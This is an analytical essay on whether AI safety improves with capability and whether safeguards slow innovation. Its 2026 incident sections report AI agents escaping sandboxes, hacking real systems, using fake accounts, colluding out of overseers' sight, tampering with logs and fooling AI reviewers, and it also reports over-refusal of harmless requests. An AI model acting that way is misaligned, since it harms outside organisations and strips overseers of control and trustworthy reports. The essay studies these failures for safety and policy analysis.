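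Other results show why developers find the outcome hard to predict. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could still adopt different values, depending on the documents they had been trained on earlier. Removing bad examples isn't dependable either. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied unwanted habits that a Gemini model had learned from another model's answers. Deleting the answers to certain prompts did not remove some of these habits, but replacing those answers with a different model's did.

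Capability can still help safety indirectly. Claude wrote the examples about ethical dilemmas, then rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's principles. Without the rewriting step, the trained model misbehaved 19 percent of the time instead of about 1 percent. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 devised the training methods itself. It reduced all ten failures studied, including deception and sycophancy, while largely preserving the trained models' capability. Its best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

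This is good evidence that AI can help make other AI systems safer, but it covers only failures that existing tests can measure. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that cheated on work that is harder to check, then wrote reports that convinced AI reviewers they had succeeded. Sometimes this worked even when the reviewer had been told to look for that exact form of cheating. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), however, Evan Hubinger judged most models of November 2025 to be pretty well aligned, though he remained very worried about future ones.

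Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can monitor it for misbehaviour, but this method may be getting less effective as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model whose reasoning is harder to monitor does not necessarily behave worse, but its developers are more likely to miss any misbehaviour. Lindsey's team is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity instead of its written reasoning.

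The table groups the main safety properties by how they have changed as models have become more capable. Much of the evidence comes from models released in 2025 or earlier.

| Tendency | Safety property | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tends to improve with capability | Avoiding common misconceptions | Correlation of 0.81 |
| | Recognising moral considerations | Correlation of 0.82, but this is knowledge, not conduct |
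| | Learning from safety examples | Larger models needed fewer rounds of training |
| Needs separate work | Resisting jailbreaks and other attacks | Size helped consistently only in models with safety training |
| | Matching confidence to accuracy | Correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy |
| | Obeying rules under pressure | Highly rated models broke them in anything from about 10 to 79 percent of tasks |
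| | Behaving well in unfamiliar situations | Depends on the kind of training, with conflicting results |
| May worsen | Not flattering the user | Correlation of −0.67 |
| | Lacking knowledge useful for attacks | Correlations of −0.81 to −0.88 |
| | Showing reasoning that monitors can read | Declines reported in recent Anthropic and OpenAI models |

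## Fewer failures with larger consequences

An AI system can fail less often than its predecessor and still pose a greater risk. In April 2026, Anthropic judged this to be true of Claude Mythos Preview, the model it shared through Project Glasswing. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and test results, the company wrote that, of all the models it had released, this one was the best aligned on essentially every dimension Anthropic could measure, but probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk.

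One test gave models a difficult job on simulated live computer systems, with little time and nobody to ask for guidance. A model failed if it took a destructive action, or if it gave up without looking properly for a safe way to finish. Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.3 percent of cases and gave up too soon in another 0.5 percent. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card, compares this 0.8 percent total with 8.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25.0 percent for Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview was also less than half as likely as Opus 4.6 to behave deceptively, and attempts to misuse it succeeded less than half as often.

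A few results were worse. Outside testers gave models a record in which an AI had already begun to undermine safety research, and let them continue it. An early version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12 percent of cases and a later one in 7 percent, compared with 3 percent for Opus 4.6. None of the models started sabotage unprompted, though they may have recognised that they were in a test.

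Anthropic explained its verdict by comparing the model to a skilled mountain guide. A novice may be more careless, but clients hire the skilled guide for harder climbs and follow her to more dangerous places, and the added danger can outweigh her caution. Mythos Preview can likewise do more damage when it goes wrong, especially because it is so good at breaking into computers. It often works in ways that are hard for an average user to follow. Because it usually does well, people give it more access and check on it less, as Anthropic's staff did.

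A guide's clients can decline the climb. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* compares the public to passengers on a plane, who cannot opt out once they are in the air.

Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all of them with earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it shut down similar evaluations for every user despite warnings to be careful. In another, a tester told the model to escape from a sealed-off computer and send a message. It did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic attributed the increase in incidents mainly to wider use.

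Rare failures are also harder to find in advance. If a failure occurs in 0.3 percent of trials, a tester needs about 1,000 trials to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If it occurs in one in a million, the tester needs about 3 million. Anthropic spent 24 hours testing the alignment of Mythos Preview before letting staff use it widely as an agent that carries out tasks by itself. The testers missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared later in monitored use.

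Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It considers separately how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt is to succeed. Better alignment lowers the first probability, but greater skill can raise the second. In one set of tests, Mythos Preview on rare occasions completed a forbidden side task unnoticed even while writing out long reasoning, which no earlier Claude model had managed.

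### How fewer failures can do more harm

The formula for expected harm shows how large these effects need to be. In an invented example, a firm uses an AI agent to maintain its customers' databases. The new version fails a tenth as often as the old one, about the same improvement as from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test. The firm therefore gives it five times as many jobs and lets it work on more important databases, where the average failure does four times as much harm.

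| | Old agent | New agent | New agent, damage held down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs a month | 10,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Chance of failure per job | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Failures a month | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Average damage per failure | $1,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected harm a month | $10,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected harm per job | $1 | 40 cents | 10 cents |

The new agent fails half as many times a month, but expected harm doubles, because the failure rate per job is a tenth of what it was, while there are five times as many jobs and the average failure does four times the damage (1/10 × 5 × 4 = 2). With the other two factors held at these values, expected harm would fall if the average damage less than doubled, the number of jobs grew less than 2.5-fold, or the failure rate fell more than 20-fold. The last column shows what happens if the firm keeps good backups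 and requires a person to approve every deletion, so that a failure does no more damage than before. Expected harm is then half what it was with the old agent.

The firm may not notice that the average damage has risen. Suppose 999 failures in every 1,000 still cost $1,000, but one costs $3 million. The average is then almost $4,000. With five failures a month, the firm can expect the expensive one about once in 17 years. Until then, it would record an average of $1,000 and conclude that the new agent had halved the harm.

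### Risk compensation

People often respond to a safety improvement by taking more risks, which is called risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975 with a study of American rules that required carmakers to fit seat belts and other protection. He concluded that the rules had not reduced road deaths overall. Some of his data suggested that they had saved people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths, as one would expect if drivers had become less careful.

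A 1980s trial with taxis in Munich tested the idea more directly. Some of the taxis had anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering while braking hard. Those taxis had about as many accidents as the others. Their drivers drove more aggressively, according to observers who did not know which taxis had the anti-lock brakes.

Other evidence goes against Peltzman. The economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied American mandatory seat belt laws and reported in 2003 that the laws clearly reduced traffic deaths. They found no significant sign that drivers who wore belts became more dangerous to others. In a 2000 review, the road safety researcher James Hedlund argued that people compensate for some safety measures and not others, depending on whether they notice the measure, whether it affects them, whether they gain something by taking more risk, and whether they are free to do so. A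 driver with anti-lock brakes can feel that the car stops better and use this to drive faster. A seat belt matters only in a crash or a sudden stop, so it gives a driver less to exploit.

A reliable AI agent seems to meet all of Hedlund's conditions. Its users see it succeed, they save time by checking less, and usually nobody stops them. Anthropic's account of its own staff fits this pattern but doesn't measure risk compensation, because there was no comparison group and the staff also had good reasons to give a better model harder work. A filter that quietly blocks dangerous commands is probably more like the seat belt, since most users never notice it.

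Compensation doesn't have to cancel a safety gain, and Peltzman's finding of a complete offset looks like the exception. In the database example, even if the firm tripled the number of jobs and each failure did twice the damage, the new agent would still do less total harm than the old one.

### A Climb to Armageddon

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, a philosophy paper subtitled *A Climb to Armageddon?*, take the idea to its extreme. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. At four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so a friend who cares about her should refuse. They argue that AI safety work may be like the chalk:

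1. *Certain failure.* AI will at some point have a serious safety failure, such as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. *Getting worse.* The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. *Comparison.* With safety measures, AI is likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. *Common decency.* Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

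It follows that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues find this conclusion highly implausible, and offer the argument as a puzzle about which premise to give up. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments do not become more dangerous over time.

They consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that making disasters rarer is not enough, since this only delays the next one until AI is more powerful. They doubt that safety can become nearly perfect, because it depends on fallible people and devices, and because preventing all harm takes much more precision than causing some. They compare this to darts, where hitting the middle of the bullseye is far harder than hitting the board. More powerful AI could also improve protection.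 But even if protection kept up with the danger on average, it would sometimes fall behind, and later lapses would do more damage.

A second reply, mitigation, is that the second premise is false because a safety net can make even a high fall harmless. Cappelen and colleagues respond that nets have to be nearly perfect too, that some losses are irreversible, and that harm can be much harder to undo than to cause. But they concede that fixing handles to the rock might be a good idea, even though the climber would get higher, because she could also grab them to slow a fall. Many AI safeguards are more like handles than chalk. A monitor that can halt an agent, for example, both prevents some failures and cuts others short.

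The third reply, which Cappelen and colleagues call holism, looks beyond the first failure. One version is that people might learn from that failure. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse. Another version is that the benefits of AI might outweigh a disaster, which they think is a gamble. The last is that a great disaster might be coming anyway, in which case it makes sense to prevent the smaller ones before it. They think this assumes too much. Preventing small disasters could even bring the great one closer, because AI that seems safe attracts funding and so develops faster, which would be risk compensation by a whole industry.

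That last reply's comparison of AI development to a series of separate climbs is flawed, because a developer whose model fails still has the model, while a climber who falls has to start again from the ground. Without safety work, an early disaster might therefore be followed by a worse one. The argument works best if an early disaster would stop people from building more powerful AI, or at least make them much more careful. But being more careful means adding safety measures, and the argument is that they shouldn't add them.

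The first premise is also doubtful, because a disaster is not certain if the chance of one falls fast enough with each generation of models. Cappelen and colleagues believe that human fallibility sets a lower limit on the chance. Even with such a limit, a disaster is certain only if people keep taking the risk indefinitely, and they could stop making AI more powerful or keep it away from the most dangerous tasks.

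Without certainty, the answer depends on the numbers. Suppose that without safety work an early disaster is certain and ends the climb. With safety work, there is a chance *p* of a later disaster that is *k* times as bad. Safety work then increases the expected harm only if

*p* × *k* > 1

If the later disaster is four times as bad, safety work is worthwhile as long as the chance of it stays below 25 percent. If it is a thousand times as bad, the chance must stay below 0.1 percent. The argument therefore still has some force against safety work that only makes AI more useful and leaves a small chance of an enormous disaster, but much less against work that limits the damage or helps people decide when to stop.

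### The incidents of 2026

Failures don't always become rarer from one model to the next. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model was roughly as aligned as Claude Opus 4.8 and slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview.

Those tests gave little warning of the break-ins Anthropic discovered over the summer. Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises, after a configuration error left the models connected to the internet. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents and called the one involving Mythos 5 the most worrying. The model had published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. It repeatedly reasoned that everything was a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When researchers replayed the episode with clearer signs that the systems were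 real, the model usually still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic thinks changes in training explain some of the improvement. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the exercise was a simulation, which was true this time. The result is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat real systems.

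The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had similar trouble when it tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models recognising that they were being tested.

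The largest incident occurred in July 2026, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. According to OpenAI's later technical report, its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't learn of the breach until a week later.

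The known damage was modest for an attack of that size. Besides the breach, OpenAI reported limited use of four accounts on other outside services, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The agents' aim was also narrow. OpenAI asked METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research. One of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026), reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were trying to cheat on a hacking test. They found a way within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept the result, and tried to tamper with logs.

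OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) notes that by communicating, the agents could pursue goals that none could have achieved alone. A failure rate measured on one agent at a time would not capture this danger. If 1,000 agents each have a one in 1,000 chance of misbehaving independently, about one will. If that agent can recruit others, hundreds may misbehave, and the damage may grow faster than the number of misbehaving agents.

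### Low risk because of limited capability

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low. The first claim in this argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that is, to be very good at doing harm unnoticed. Other claims concern the models' alignment and the safeguards around them.

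Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples in the confidential version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

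This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of its report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already based its judgement that the risk was low partly on the limits of the models of that time.

If METR is right, progress in AI is undermining the main reason to think the risk is low. Better alignment and safeguards could replace it, but METR did not find that they had done so yet. There are signs that the limits are already weakening. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold for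 AI that automates research.

### Why incident counts are not failure rates

Public counts of AI incidents don't show whether AI is becoming safer, because nobody has counted how often people use AI. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55 percent. Incidents per use fell by 22 percent if people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, but rose by 29 percent if they used it only 20 percent more.

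The number of failures is uncertain too, because the database depends largely on news reports. If journalists covered 10 percent of incidents in 2024 and 20 percent in 2025, the true totals would be 2,330 and 1,810, a fall of 22 percent. The count also doesn't measure severity, since an attack by 700 agents and a chatbot's bad advice to one customer may each be a single entry.

Even when a company has complete records, its failure rate depends on which runs it counts. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work for break-ins like those of the summer and found seven runs, or one in 69 million. That rate is low largely because the model had no occasion to attack anyone in most of those transcripts. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts from hacking exercises in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and found six, or one in 23,500.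 In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 overstepped in about one run in five. For an organisation that plans to give Mythos 5 a hacking task with internet access and no safeguards, one in five is the most relevant estimate.

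## Whether safeguards slow innovation

In the database example, backups and human approval of deletions cut the new agent's expected harm by three quarters. They also cost money, and an agent that waits for approval finishes later. Many people nevertheless deny that society has to choose between safety and progress. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, rejected the "false choice" between protecting the public and advancing innovation in a London speech just before a summit on AI safety, and asked for laws that would do both (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). She said that without strong oversight, some technology companies put profit before their customers and the public. That is a reason to regulate, but it isn't evidence of how much money or time regulation takes.

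Yoshua Bengio, who led the work on the *International AI Safety Report*, and Daniel Privitera, who directs a research centre on AI risks, made a fuller case in TIME shortly before the same summit. "We do not have to choose," they wrote, proposing four policies they considered compatible. Governments would fund useful applications of existing models, pay for much more safety research, bring AI under democratic oversight, and have outsiders test new models while tracking who owns the chips needed to train them. The developers of large models would be responsible for making them safe, so that this responsibility would not fall on a three-person start-up building on one.

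Bengio and Privitera also described some conflicts. Restricting open-source models may keep a dangerous tool from terrorists, but it leaves more power with a few companies. They added that the world might at some point need to slow or pause certain kinds of AI development. A pause gives up speed for safety, so their claim fits the four policies better than everything a government might have to do.

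### The argument for having both

The usual argument has three premises:

1. Some safeguards also improve the product.
2. Accidents can destroy the market for a product.
3. People make more use of technology that they trust.

Therefore safety and innovation can rise together.

Some safeguards improve the product. Passengers want a robotaxi that avoids collisions, and companies want an agent that does not delete their records. Other safeguards do not benefit most customers. A filter that stops a model from explaining how to grow a dangerous virus does not help an honest virologist and may hinder her work.

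Accidents can also ruin a company. In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, Waymo's former rival, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business 14 months later, though it also cited the cost and the competition. But Waymo kept growing, so the accident did not destroy the market. Fear of ruin motivates a company only up to a point, because a firm worth $1 billion can lose no more than that, even if its product does $50 billion of damage to other people.

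Trust is probably the weakest of the three. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in 2025 that AI "needs the confidence of the people and has to be safe". Confidence and safety are different things. Most customers can't inspect a model, so they judge it by its reputation and their own experience with it. A company can gain their trust by avoiding small, visible errors while neglecting a rare and serious one.

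The premises support the conclusion that safety and innovation *can* rise together, since a single safeguard that improves the product is enough for that. They don't show that the two always will. Anyone who wants new laws must also explain why companies would need to be forced to do something profitable. One possible explanation is that managers overlook good opportunities. Another is that the benefits go to people outside the company, in which case a safeguard may be well worth having and still leave the company with less money for new products.

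### A curve with room below it

A company has to trade innovation against safety only if it has already reached one of the best combinations of the two that anyone currently knows how to achieve. On a graph with innovation on one axis and safety on the other, these combinations form a curve that economists call a production-possibility frontier. A company below the curve can improve on both counts.

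Suppose that I stands for innovation and S for safety, both on an invented scale from 0 to 10, and that the curve is

I² + S² = 100

| Safety | Most innovation possible |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 9.8 |
| 6 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 6.0 |
| 9 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 0 |

A company that scores 5 for both safety and innovation is below the curve. It could move to 8 for safety and 6 for innovation, so it does not yet have to choose between them. Once there, it could raise safety to 9 only by letting innovation fall to 4.4. On this curve, the first two points of safety lower innovation very little, while the last point lowers it by more than four. The real curve may have a different shape, but people tend to start with the safeguards that slow innovation least, so later ones will usually slow it more.

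Research can make more safety and more innovation possible at the same time, as AI has done by greatly reducing the work formal verification takes. A bad rule leaves companies with less of both than they could otherwise achieve. If a developer has to file the same report with five agencies in five formats, its engineers have less time for both testing and new products.

Nobody can plot the actual tradeoff between safety and innovation for AI, but researchers can measure how a particular safeguard added by a developer affects safety and performance. They can also measure how a new government rule affects investment and new products, although they can rarely measure the safety gained.

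### What critics of regulation fear

JD Vance, Harris's successor as US vice president, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He complained that conferences on new technology are often "too self-conscious, too risk-averse" (*JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit*, report his warning that a new industrial revolution will never happen "if overregulation deters innovators from taking the risks necessary". The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a defence of permissionless innovation, the principle that people should be free to try things without asking first, which is similar to Wildavsky's view.

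James Lewis gives the reasoning in more detail in *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. He argues that innovation requires an unusual willingness to take risks, and that rules based on predicted harm add costs that deter small, new companies most, before anyone knows whether the harm is real. As evidence, he says French and German output grew at a quarter of the American and Chinese rate because European rules had slowed the move to digital business, but he cites no study for this. The comparison can't isolate the effect of regulation, because China was catching up from a much lower income and Europe also differs from the United States in population growth, energy prices and supply of venture capital.

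The point about small companies is stronger. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei suggested that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments and independent audits, among other measures. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, replied that the plan was "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it was supposed to restrain, because such rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). An audit costing $5 million would take 0.05 percent of the revenue of a company that brings in $10 billion, and half the revenue of one that brings in $10 million. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, but VandeHei and Allen note the long-standing worry that small models are dangerous too, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

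Some institutions now openly accept more risk in exchange for speed. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that NATO published a plan in 2025 to put new technologies to use within 24 months, and that NATO said this meant accepting some procedural risk.

Yet many critics of regulation also believe that safeguards and innovation are compatible. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) opposes "heavy-handed" rules but thinks that light-touch ones could address the core concerns without sacrificing innovation. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026), which published that piece, had responded to an AI incident in the summer by asking for better testing environments instead of a pause. In Paris, von der Leyen defended the European Union's AI law and promised to cut red tape. Harris could have agreed with much of this.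 These people disagree about which rules would do little harm to innovation, and that is partly a question of fact.

### What safety training costs a model

The best-known case of safety and usefulness rising together is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started with GPT-3, which was trained to continue text and often failed to do what users wanted. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's answers from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings, then adjusted GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model predicted people would rank highly.

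People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 of the same size about 85 percent of the time. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks based on a given text, InstructGPT made things up in 21 percent of its answers, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It also produced about 25 percent less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful. InstructGPT's extra training took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

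GPT-3 was evidently far below the curve. But most of the gain in popularity came from teaching the model to follow instructions, and during training OpenAI had told the contractors to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness. When asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3. It also did worse on some reading tests and at translating French into English. OpenAI recovered most of that loss by mixing the kind of text GPT-3 was originally trained on into the new training.

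Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax, which includes time and money as well as performance. The tax can be very large for models that reason at length before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. They compared two sets of examples: DirectRefusal, which had a short, fixed line of thought before each refusal, and a set from the SafeChain collection, which had long reasoning. They measured the model's accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and counted how many of 1,000 harmful questions it answered harmfully.

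| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training the model to reason had made it more capable but also much more likely to help with harmful requests. Safety training with DirectRefusal nearly eliminated the harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before it was trained to reason. Safety training with SafeChain lowered accuracy by only seven points, but it removed just half of the harmful answers. Both required very little computation, and even the longer training run took only about 15 minutes on eight chips.

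Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable with this way of training, but some of their results suggest that the method was simply poor. When they trained another model, LIMO, on SafeChain, its accuracy on a science test fell from 49 to 41 percent and its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5 to 30.5 percent. A third model, made by DeepSeek, lost only one point on the same test but became only a little safer. Huang and colleagues suspected that the loss was small because SafeChain's examples had come from a closely related model and so were already in a familiar style.

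Xie, Huang and colleagues tested that idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). They had a model with 7 billion parameters rewrite the safety examples in its own words, discarded rewrites that were rambling or included comments on the task, and trained the model on the rest. Before any safety training, the model averaged 57.8 percent accuracy and responded safely to 38.3 percent of harmful requests.

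| Safety examples | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, rewritten | Safe responses, original wording | Safe responses, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting the R1-ACT examples doubled the model's accuracy without making it less safe on average across three tests. On a fourth test, both versions still gave harmful answers about 40 percent of the time. Much of the original loss in accuracy was therefore avoidable, but even the best result was nine points below the model's starting accuracy. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) had likewise found that earlier remedies reduced the loss without quite removing it.

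The most ambitious recent attempt to remove it comes from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*. They define the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance, or zero if there is no drop:

safety tax = max(0, performance before − performance after)

Training changes a model in many small steps. The direction that improves safety fastest may conflict with the one that improves reasoning fastest. A step towards safety would then partly damage reasoning, and the method removes the part that does. In two dimensions, suppose that reasoning improves fastest along (1, 0) and safety along (−3, 4). The −3 would damage reasoning, so the model takes the step (0, 4) instead. That step has a length of 4 instead of 5, so the model learns less about safety from it. To limit this loss, the method uses reasoning exercises that conflict with safety as little as possible. Sun, Liu and colleagues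 prove that the remaining harm to reasoning is small if the steps are small.

The method almost eliminated the tax, as defined above. On a model with 7 billion parameters, it raised the average safety score from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average for general ability fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. However, the score on one of the two coding tests fell by six points. Models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters became slightly more capable overall.

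But the definition leaves out wrongful refusals. Sun, Liu and colleagues also gave the 7-billion-parameter model harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The original model refused 4.7 percent of them. Another version refused 47.7 percent, and its identical results on two safety tests suggest that it is the one that produced the headline scores. Training on harmless examples reduced the rate to 22.3 percent but made the model slightly less safe. These requests are chosen to be confusing, so the rates for ordinary users would be much lower. Still, the increase in refusals would matter to a nurse who asks about a lethal dose in order to avoid one, and a mathematics test would not detect it.

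These reasoning models are small compared with leading commercial ones, except for a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Sun, Liu and colleagues also trained. Its score for safe reasoning rose from 38 to 73, while its score on a broad knowledge test fell by about one point. Commercial developers have more data and more time to tune their methods. The training methods that Claude Opus 4.8 devised also largely preserved capability. I think these results suggest that careful safety training now only slightly reduces a model's ability to solve problems, and that it is harder to keep the model from refusing people who mean no harm.

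### What rules cost an economy

Most of the literature on the claim that rules can help innovation is about pollution. Michael Porter, a business professor at Harvard, proposed in 1991 that strict but well-designed environmental rules could make companies more competitive. He and Claas van der Linde argued in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995) that pollution is often wasted material, and that busy managers overlook ways to save it. They argued that a rule that sets a goal but leaves the method open would make managers look for these ways, and that what they found might be worth more than the cost of complying. Dutch flower growers, for example, were contaminating soil and groundwater with pesticides and fertiliser. They began growing flowers in water and rock wool in closed greenhouses, which cut their use of chemicals and improved the flowers.

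Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied the same year that such success stories were hand-picked, and that companies seldom pass up that much money. Adam Jaffe and Palmer then tested part of the theory on American manufacturing in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997). When an industry's pollution-control costs rose by 10 percent, its research spending later rose by about 1.5 percent, but it did not obtain more patents. Some of the extra research may have displaced work on new products.

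Later reviews support the modest version of the hypothesis better than the bold one. In *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (2013), Ambec, Cohen and colleagues found fairly clear evidence that environmental rules stimulate some innovation, but mixed evidence that they make companies more competitive. Cohen and Tubb (2018) combined 103 studies of competitiveness and found that the most common result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more likely for regions and countries than for individual companies. These findings count against the fear that every rule is ruinous, but they give little support to the hope that rules will pay for themselves.

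The comparison with AI is only partly apt. An agent's mistakes are wasteful, as pollution is, because somebody has to pay to redo the work, so a rule that made developers reduce them might well save money. But when a model helps a scammer write a letter, the developer wastes nothing, so preventing it doesn't save the developer money.

Evidence of harm to innovation comes from France, where many labour rules, such as the requirement to set up a works council, begin to apply when a company reaches 50 employees. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2021), used this threshold to study what companies do to avoid regulation. Companies just below it were less likely to have patents than the general pattern would predict. When demand for their exports rose, they also responded with less innovation than other companies, presumably because growth would have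 taken them over the threshold. Using an economic model, Aghion and colleagues estimated that the rules act like a tax of about 2.5 percent on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5 to 6 percent. Most of the loss was in minor improvements, and there was little effect on radical inventions.

The study covers French labour rules and was not designed to measure what workers gain from them. But it is directly relevant to the exemption for small companies that would answer Sacks. An exemption spares a start-up the cost of an audit but also gives it a reason to stay small. Lawmakers can weaken that incentive by phasing duties in, or by basing them on what a model can do instead of how many people a company employs.

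European privacy law offers a closer parallel, because it covers digital products and applies to both large and small companies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts how companies collect and use personal data. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps left the store after the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. The researchers argue that some of the apps that were never released would have been popular, because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed. They estimate that in the long run users lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps. This estimate relies heavily on the timing of the changes, so anything else that changed in the store that spring could have affected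 it.

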